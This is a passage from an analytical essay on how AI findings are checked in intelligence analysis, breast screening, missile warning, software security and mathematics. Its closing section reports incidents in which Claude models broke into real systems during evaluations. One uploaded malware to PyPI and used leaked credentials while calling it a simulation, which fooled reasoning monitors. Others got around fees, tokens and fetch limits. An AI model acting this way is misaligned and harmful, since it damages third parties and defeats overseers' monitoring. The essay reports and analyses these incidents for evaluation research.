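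7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. List future signs that would change the conclusion.

The last step could have helped the Israeli analysts of 1973, who explained away troop movements as an exercise. The fifth, which counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, is much harder to defend. Suppose four reports fit an attack very well and one conflicts with it strongly, so the attack scores −2. An exercise neither fits nor conflicts with the first four reports and conflicts mildly with the fifth, so it scores −1 and wins, even though four reports pointed to an attack. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) suggests that this rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued that a single black swan disproves "all swans are white", but few intelligence questions have evidence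 that decisive.

ACH also gives analysts nowhere to enter base rates. Its table doesn't show which rows depend on each other, so ten reports from one guard could count ten times unless the analyst noticed and merged them.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to use ACH after half a day's training, while the rest worked however they liked and had the training afterwards. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) was in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the man had.

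The task supplied all the numbers, so it had a correct answer. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that the man was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda. Without base rates, the same calculation narrowly favours the Acanda, who made up only 5% of the population and were the least likely answer.

| | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
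|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the process look more thorough, and in some ways it was, but the analysts who used it were hardly more likely to choose the right tribe. They also mostly ignored the base rates, although the task provided them.

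Mandel and colleagues report a similar result for the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. The ACH group was better at judging which evidence was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The two papers describe one experiment, so their findings are not independent.

Arithmetic done after the analysts had finished did help. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability (adding up to 100%, for instance) and then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61%. This is a good reason to ask several analysts for numbers, although the method would not help if they had all relied on the same false report.

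The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with ACH raising or lowering the share of correct choices by 20 percentage points. The analysts averaged only 14 months of experience, and only five of the 25 in the ACH group based their conclusion solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires. The experiment is therefore better evidence about half a day of ACH training than about ACH used by experts. The task was also unusually tidy, because the base rates were known and the captors had given the source a truth serum. A supporter could fairly say that Heuer designed ACH for cases with neither advantage.

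But the other evidence for ACH is also weak. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants without experience of analysis, but not among those with some. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that intelligence agencies adopted much of their tradecraft because respected insiders recommended it, without testing whether it worked.

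A language model could fill in an ACH table in seconds and follow all eight steps more faithfully than these analysts did. But following the method faithfully would also mean consistently neglecting base rates. Where good numbers exist, an agency would do better to have software apply Bayes' rule and have people check whether the numbers are right.

### What a machine would have to do

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) was an early attempt to apply Directive 203 to language models. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, examined only two of the directive's nine standards. He asked what a tool would need to do to separate information from judgement and to consider alternatives.

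McMahon's example is a surveillance team following a suspected spy, who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside. A tool that summarised this as "the subject drove evasively" would already have made a judgement. McMahon would want it to report what the driver did, quote the team's words and link to the original report. It could then suggest that the man was trying to shake off surveillance, citing a source on how people do this. If a later report showed that someone else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion. It would also have to offer plausible alternatives and explain why they were less convincing.

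McMahon thought AI tools might well do all this but did not report a test. Two years later there was still little evidence on the most basic requirement, that a tool should not make things up. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in investigations that use public information and in related work on cyber threats. More than 20 listed invented content as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete system for this kind of work produced it, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

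Even a 4% invention rate might be too high. If that rate applied independently to each statement, a report with 25 statements would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one invention. The review used studies chosen partly by hand, so it may have missed some measurements, but it would be surprising if it had missed many.

The review also shows that models' results depend heavily on the choice of test. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. In another test, models had to do an analyst's job of sorting a stream of reports, researching the important ones and writing up the results. None produced acceptable work on the harder parts. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o and would probably do better on both, but an agency would still learn more from the second kind of test. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers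 had concentrated on collecting and analysing information and paid much less attention to verifying it, and that nobody had tested the more autonomous systems against an opponent trying to fool them.

### What a citation can prove

One way to limit fabrication by a machine is to make it cite evidence for everything it writes. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for malicious software. The system runs a suspicious program on an isolated computer, records what the program does and grades each piece of evidence. The top grade, "corroborated", requires at least one source besides the isolated computer. Evidence without one gets a middle grade if it is strong or long-lasting, and the lowest grade otherwise. Only corroborated evidence may trigger an automatic defence, such as blocking an address.

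A language model then writes a summary, citing the evidence for each statement. In a test on 35 malicious programs, it wrote 437 statements:

| | Statements | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence that exists | 121 (28%) | Shows it |
| Cites nothing | 263 (60%) | Shows it, marked as unsupported |
| Cites evidence that does not exist | 53 (12%) | Deletes it |

The model was small and already old by 2026, and a stronger one would probably invent fewer references. It also did better when it had more evidence. For the 11 programs with the most, 79% of its statements cited evidence that existed. The design is sensible because deleting a false reference does not depend on the model being honest or capable.

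The grades were less reliable. Of 489 pieces of evidence, 48 counted as corroborated, but 34 of those received the top grade because they were listed in the same public database from which the researchers had taken their malicious programs. That is circular reporting, as Kekatos and colleagues more or less acknowledge when they call those matches a consistency check. Only the other 14 pieces, about 3% of the total, had independent support.

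The paper also states that its test measured whether the cited evidence existed, not whether it supported the statement. An analyst briefly checked the statements with valid citations and found no unsupported claims, but this was not a full study.

A statement can be wrong even when its citation supports it. The American estimate on Iraq could have accurately cited Curveball's reports, which described mobile factories that did not exist. A program that called the building in Minab a military site could also have correctly cited the official target database. Citations are valuable because they let a reader trace a claim to its source, but the reader still has to ask whether the source is right and up to date, and whether the conclusion follows from it.

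The reader also has to ask what the writer left out. Suppose there are ten independent reports about a brigade. Four are twice as likely to appear if it is preparing an attack, and six are twice as likely to appear if it is on an exercise. If the odds start even, the ten reports together lower the probability that it is preparing an attack to 20%. A summary that cited only the four that point to an attack would raise it to 94%, and checking the citations would not reveal the omission.

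Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information. To enforce this rule on a machine, a reviewer would need a list of what the machine read but did not use, as well as what it cited. Software can easily produce that list, but a person would still have to review it.

### Proposals to revise tradecraft

The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reported in June 2026 that CIA analysts are already experimenting with ways to validate and cite insights from AI. The agency was managing more than 300 AI projects by April, according to SCSP. The rules for analysts only partly cover this work. Directive 203 does not mention AI, and ODNI's newer citation standard, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, may not apply when a model summarises a secret intercept, because that standard concerns public and commercial information.

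McMahon proposed adding a paragraph to the directive that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their "own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This establishes who is responsible but leaves it less clear how anyone would enforce the rule, because an analyst who has read a fluent draft may be unable to tell which conclusions they would have reached alone. McMahon also recognised that analysts may not know when AI shaped the material that reached them, so his wording covers only their own judgements and not the earlier processing.

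In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an essay in a CIA journal, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University proposes that analysts separate what AI contributed from what people did and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would also keep audit logs and review them when a judgement based on AI turned out to be wrong. Recording prompts seems especially useful. If an officer had asked a model to show that a brigade was preparing to fire, a reviewer could see the leading question in the log, though it would not appear in the finished report.

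However, Pfaff also argues that AI influences how analysts frame a problem. If she is right, marking the sentences that a machine wrote will miss much of its influence. An analyst might write every word of a report on a question that a model suggested, which only a log of the whole exchange would record. Pfaff also claims that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model asked whether it can reason will answer that it cannot create new knowledge. That is poor evidence, since a model's description of itself may be wrong, but her case for keeping records does not depend on it.

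Others disagree about whether the greater danger is moving too fast or too slowly. Edmondson worries that fast platforms make restraint harder and wants analysts to state which "posture" they have chosen, which might mean labelling a product as a quick reading or a considered judgement. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. He thinks customers' demands now require radical changes to how agencies produce intelligence, and he proposes new investments and policies to make them.

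The disagreement depends partly on what customers would do if agencies were slower than the alternatives. A commander who can get an answer from a commercial AI tool in a minute may not wait a day for a better one. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that agencies should offer rigour, because others will compete on speed and scale. That seems right for decisions that can wait a day. But if a missile launcher may drive away within the hour, a careful report tomorrow will come too late, and the agency needs a fast method with a known error rate.

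The most radical proposal, from The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, is to replace the finished report as the main product with a continuing assessment that AI runs and adapts to each customer. This is attractive because a report starts going out of date the day it appears, and a process that kept checking could have detected the school in Minab.

The article also says that analytic accuracy would become measurable "for the first time in history", but Mandel and Barnes had measured it 12 years earlier, with 15 analysts and a ten-point scale. More worryingly, the article presents it as an advantage that handling sources and making judgements would "collapse into a single operation". Directive 203 keeps these apart so that a reader can reject a judgement and still use the information behind it. A process that merged them would need another way to let readers do that.

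A continuing assessment could also be harder to score than a report. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 10% for 29 days and raises it to 90% on the thirtieth, just before the attack. The last update is very good, but a commander who read the assessment on day 20 might have sent half the garrison on leave because of it. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The last update scores 0.01, while the average over the month is 0.78. An agency that adopted such a system would need to save a copy of the assessment each time somebody relied on it, and score those copies.

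## How medicine, missile warning and software security test machine findings

Scoring a saved assessment works only if someone eventually learns what was true. Radiologists, missile-warning crews and software maintainers usually do, but their tests differ because some findings are far easier to check than others and because learning the truth can take anywhere from seconds to years.

### Breast screening

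Doctors check a suspicious mammogram by calling the woman back for more scans and sometimes a biopsy, and she usually has an answer within weeks. If a mammogram misses a cancer, it may take years to find out, because doctors don't biopsy women who seem healthy.

American clinics began using computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. These early programs marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to recheck. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 on 222,135 women screened at 43 sites, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven sites, which is about 30 more false positives per 1,000 women without cancer. Precision fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, but the cancer detection rate did not change, as Contemporary OB/GYN reported.

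Seven sites is a small number, and a 2008 study reached a different result. Its lead author, Gromet, said in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that CAD helped a single radiologist find more cancers with only a small rise in recalls (women called back). Both studies evaluated software that is now about two decades old. Fenton's method remains more useful than his numbers because he measured what happened to the women after a clinic adopted the program, not just how well it marked images.

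The largest modern test is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest.

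| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |

The recall rates come from an interim analysis described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the detection rates come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The position paper also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The other figures are from RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners.

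Finding 29% more cancers with 44% less reading did not prove that the women were better off. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding one leads to unnecessary surgery or drugs. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. These tumours still count as successes in a tally of detected cancers, and a biopsy does not expose the mistake, because the tumour really is cancer.

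The trial therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. If a program finds dangerous tumours earlier, fewer of them should appear this way. Random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, so researchers could compare them without knowing whether every woman had cancer.

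The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, which works out at about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial showed non-inferiority, as it aimed to, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a gap of 11 women.

Screening also found about 75 more cancers in the AI group. If AI prevented about 11 interval cancers, the other 64 or so would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm, and the trial does not yet show how many fall into each category. The position paper takes an optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Being invasive makes a tumour less likely to be harmless, but being small does not. The 81% figure does not show how many were harmless,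 since overdiagnosed cancers count towards it too.

The final interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women enrolled, and by then hospitals may well have been using a newer version of the program. It will take even longer to learn whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

### Two kinds of sensor

Missile-warning crews cannot wait that long. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner. A warning will prove true or false within that time even if nobody checks it. A few officers can check it in a few minutes, but those minutes may be a large part of the time a president has to decide.

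The United States treats a missile attack as confirmed only when two physically different kinds of sensor have detected it, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself, but only after it has risen above their horizon, perhaps ten minutes later. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but not in a radar, while the rising moon, which caused a false alarm at an American radar in Greenland in 1960, does not resemble rocket exhaust in a satellite's infrared data.

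If two kinds of sensor each give one false alarm a year, at random times, the chance that the two alarms come within half an hour of each other is about one in 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A false confirmation would then occur about once in 8,760 years. But if both sensors send their data through one computer that shows a false attack once in 20 years, false confirmations will occur about that often, however good the sensors are.

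The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were of this second kind. On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

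In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of 0s in messages that gave the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The totals on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors detected no missiles. Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported to the Senate that year that over 18 months there had been 147 false alarms serious enough to need evaluating, and four others that were more serious.

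The two-sensor rule held on both occasions only because officers did not rely on the screens. A realistic exercise would probably simulate both satellite and radar data, so an officer who saw only the display in 1979 could have thought that both sensors had confirmed an attack.

On 26 September 1983, sensors in a new Soviet satellite system falsely showed one American missile launch and then four more, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

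Soviet radars detected no missiles, but at first they would not have detected a real attack either, because the missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov had to decide what to report before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. The two-sensor rule would have protected against this error only if his superiors were willing to wait for the radar data.

Agreement between sensors cannot establish what a rocket is for. The rocket that Russian radar crews tracked off Norway in January 1995 was real, but it was carrying instruments to study the northern lights.

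American proposals to use AI in nuclear warning mostly concern sorting and combining sensor data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders decide but must never decide for them. The next month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in 2019, proposing an automated system that could detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen in advance.

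Even the modest version could undo the two-sensor rule. If a program merged the infrared and radar data into one score, a commander could no longer see whether both sensors had detected something, and a fault in the program would affect the data from both. The program could still be useful if the screen also showed each sensor's result, received by a separate route. It would also be difficult to train, because no one has recorded a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to rely on tests, ordinary launches and simulations, and nobody could measure how often the program recognised a real attack.

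### The reports that flooded curl

Software maintainers can often check a finding by running the code, but checking a finding still costs far more than producing one. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes Contrast Security, a company that sells security products, on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. By the company's figures, a finding costs about 9 cents to generate and $36 to check.

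Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay a bounty to anyone who reported a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Some people submitted AI-written reports without checking them, and the number of these reports increased sharply during 2025. One report described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened, and it included an invented record of the session in which the crash supposedly occurred. Maintainers had to read each report closely enough to tell whether the vulnerability was real. The share of reports that were real fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to LWN, a news site that covers free software.

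Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people did little good because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. He stopped the bounty at the end of January 2026 because he thought people would keep submitting reports as long as each one might earn them money.

Two months later, in April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the worthless reports had gone and that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before AI. His new problem was volume, as reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Better models were probably the main reason for the change, since contributors to more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty may also have improved the quality of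 reports by driving away people who only wanted money, but curl's figures cannot separate the two effects.

The volume kept rising. In May curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes a period of about ten a day. From 26 October the project made all reports of low or medium severity public so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but says the key maintainers were overloaded and had to do something to "survive".

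### What a reproducer proves

A bug report is much easier to check if it comes with a reproducer, a small program or file that triggers the fault. If the maintainer runs it and nothing happens, the report has failed, at least on that system. Fabricated reports cannot pass this test, and the maintainer does not have to rely on how competent the writer sounds.

Reproducers used to be hard to make, so they also showed that the reporter had put in effort. They no longer show this because, as Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop*, AI reports now often include good ones, and producing one takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer still shows that a fault exists, but it is little evidence of whether the fault matters. AI tools often make curl misbehave with strange combinations of settings that no one is likely to use.

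In November Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service that the project had joined, along with their reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The precision of these reports was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if any real fault does. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the 15–16% from April. The finding that was completely wrong came with a proposed repair that would have created the flaw the finding described.

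The same ambiguity affects the best-known figures for AI vulnerability research. Anthropic has searched open-source software using Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first shared only with selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and other Claude models. By 2 November 2026 it had 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. The valid findings include real bugs that maintainers would decline to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the code.

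The 94.2% validity rate may also not apply to the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic puts the most serious ones first in the queue. The model's severity ratings are less reliable than its bug findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 62.4%.

In May, Mythos's first scan of curl flagged five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the publicity about the model was mostly marketing, but that conclusion now looks premature. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, writes that he joined the scanning service because Anthropic had since reported a high-severity flaw in curl.

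### Valid findings that nobody has fixed

Once most reports describe real faults, better filtering cannot remove much of the work. Stenberg says a report takes hours or days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. In May, Anthropic said serious bugs took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's count posted on the security site Openwall (2026).

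| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have been fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to have been fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day over this period, and maintainers fixed about three a day. The share of reports fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. The backlog overstates how far behind maintainers are, because many reports were recent and Anthropic does not hear about every repair. Over 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some will turn out to be false.

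In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders could not check Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic now publishes a ledger that partly addresses his criticism. For each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the ledger lists a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the details have changed. A hash cannot show that a finding is correct or important.

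The surge in vulnerability reports extends well beyond Anthropic's. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. It also describes outages that month at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking things. Even when a report is correct, a maintainer can do harm by acting on it too quickly.

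### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics can come closer than software to removing the work of checking. People or AI systems can write proofs as code in a language called Lean, and its checker tests whether every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The checker rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive it looks, and no expert has to read the proof.

Checking proofs by machine saves a lot of expert review in cryptography. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a 63-page paper describing a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematical problems behind many of the codes intended to resist quantum computers. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, guessed that only a few cryptographers could follow all of it. Eight days after Chen posted the paper, two researchers independently found a mistake on page 37, and the attack as written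 does not work. A machine check would have rejected the proof at that step.

Anthropic's four papers on lattices, published in November 2026, came with Lean proofs. The main result is a new quantum attack on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure and underlie two American standards, ML-KEM (for exchanging keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures). The proofs are correct, but a system administrator still needed to know whether to stop using the standards.

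On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. CIRG found that the attack needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already well beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

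The new result concerns how the difficulty grows. For lattices with a fixed number of components, the attack takes roughly

n^(c × log₂ n) steps

where n is the size of each component and c is a constant that the general formula leaves open. As n increases, this grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected the difficulty to grow. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components instead, so the formula alone says little about them. With n at 256, log₂ n is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which large computing centres can manage on ordinary machines. If c were 20, it would take 2¹²⁸⁰. (These values of c are only illustrations.)

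CIRG used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so its answer to the practical question relies on expert judgement and AI-assisted estimates, not the Lean proofs. It expects the attack to improve and recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant codes, using the highest security level an application can support. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, likewise says that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

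Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches what the paper says in English. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that formal correctness does not make a theorem equivalent to every published claim. If a definition in the code covers fewer cases than a reader assumes, the proof can pass and still mislead the reader. This check takes far less reading than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

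CIRG asked AI companies to also report which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they put in. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. This result is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic tried hard, just as a satellite search that finds nothing means little when clouds block the view.

### What intelligence agencies can borrow

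Agencies can borrow two-sensor confirmation more directly than the other tests, at least for physical objects. A painted decoy may fool a camera but will not have a warm engine, and fooling an infrared sensor and a radar as well takes more work. The data should reach the analyst by separate routes, and a program that combines them should still show each sensor's result. The method is much less useful for intentions, because no sensor detects a decision to invade, and two informants inside a ministry don't independently confirm each other if both depend on what the minister tells his staff.

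Agencies could also run trials like MASAI on routine detection work. An agency could randomly assign half of its images to AI-supported review and half to its normal procedure. In each group, it could then count the launchers that an opponent later fired or moved from sites reviewers had recently marked empty, which would be the equivalent of MASAI's interval cancers. The agency could learn which procedure misses more launchers without knowing what every image contained.

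This would work only where similar cases are common and enough of the misses eventually come to light. Launchers that stay hidden would never be counted. Opponents, unlike tumours, also adapt to a screening program, so a trial result could go out of date within months. For example, an opponent that learned the program missed vehicles under a certain kind of net would use more of those nets.

The demand for a reproducer also applies to the parts of an intelligence report that someone else can repeat. An office that reports a flagged vehicle could be required to attach the image, coordinates and measurements, so that an analyst elsewhere can measure it again in a minute. This would move some of the work back to whoever generates the flags, just as curl's maintainers want people who report bugs to do more of the work. A second measurement could confirm that the vehicle is twelve metres long,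 but the vehicle might still be a decoy. Analysts also can't repeat some kinds of evidence, such as a conversation that an informant claims to have overheard.

Secrecy rules out curl's other remedy, asking the public for help. An agency that published its minor leads would tell an opponent what it had noticed and probably how. It could show the leads to more cleared analysts, but there are far fewer of them than members of the public, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

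Hashes suit secret work well. An agency could give a legislative committee the hash of each important judgement on the day it was issued. If the committee later had the right to see the originals, it could confirm that nobody had rewritten them since. The agency would need to add random text to each judgement before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short sentence such as "the brigade will probably attack" and check the guess against the hash. The committee would also have to choose which originals to see, or the agency might reveal only its successes.

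Formal proof has the smallest role. A program can check that probabilities add up to 100%, that a conclusion follows from its stated premises or that a date is possible. A date check would have caught the impossible date in the forged Niger documents. But a competent forger would avoid such errors, and no proof can establish that an informant is honest.

A surprise invasion is the hardest case because it may happen only once, it leaves no time for a trial, and the opponent is trying to hide it. A false alarm may be impossible to recognise even afterwards, because if no attack comes, the warning might have been wrong or the defenders' response might have deterred the attack. Analysts facing such a case can follow the example of the bomber crews of June 1980, who started their engines but did not take off while officers checked the sensors. Precautions like this need less evidence than a strike,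 but an opponent who sees them may think it is about to be attacked.

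## Evidence about AI systems gathered by AI systems

AI safety researchers, like intelligence analysts, have to judge what a subject would do from fragments of what it has done. They want to know a model's dispositions, or how it tends to behave, including in situations nobody has tried yet. Most of their evidence is transcripts, which record what a model wrote and which tools it used. A model may detect that researchers are watching and behave differently, much as an army hides its tanks when a satellite is due. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so other models read most of them.

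Unlike intelligence analysts, researchers studying an AI model can control their subject. No Israeli analyst could rerun the first week of October 1973 with one fact changed to see whether Egypt still attacked, but a researcher can restart a model from almost any point in a transcript, edit one fact and count how often the outcome changes. Researchers can also question separate copies of the model without affecting the original run and, with enough access, measure the activity inside the model as it works. The transcript records what the model did, so the open questions are usually why it did so and whether it would do it again.

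### A search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three such incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet.

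That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, made up of seven test runs, and nothing else as severe.

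Seven runs in 481 million is a base rate of about one in 69 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, a small team would have needed a few days to separate about 920 false flags from the seven correct ones. Searching without a machine would have been impractical, because one person reading all 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each would need about 150 years of full-time work.

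Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search works. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also had a lot in common, since one outside partner had built all the tests involved. The search's designers also already knew what three or four of them looked like. Planting disguised copies among the 481 million would have given a better estimate of the miss rate.

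Claude was also reviewing Claude, and models from the same company share some errors. In one worrying example, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the worst of the incidents, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, it repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation.

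Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It had published quickly to disclose the incidents, and the model's version of events is the easiest one to adopt when a transcript is read quickly.

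The September search was an all-clear only for incidents as bad as the four. A month later Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- worked around a token or a fee to reach restricted data;
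- used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have little means of checking whether the impact was minimal.

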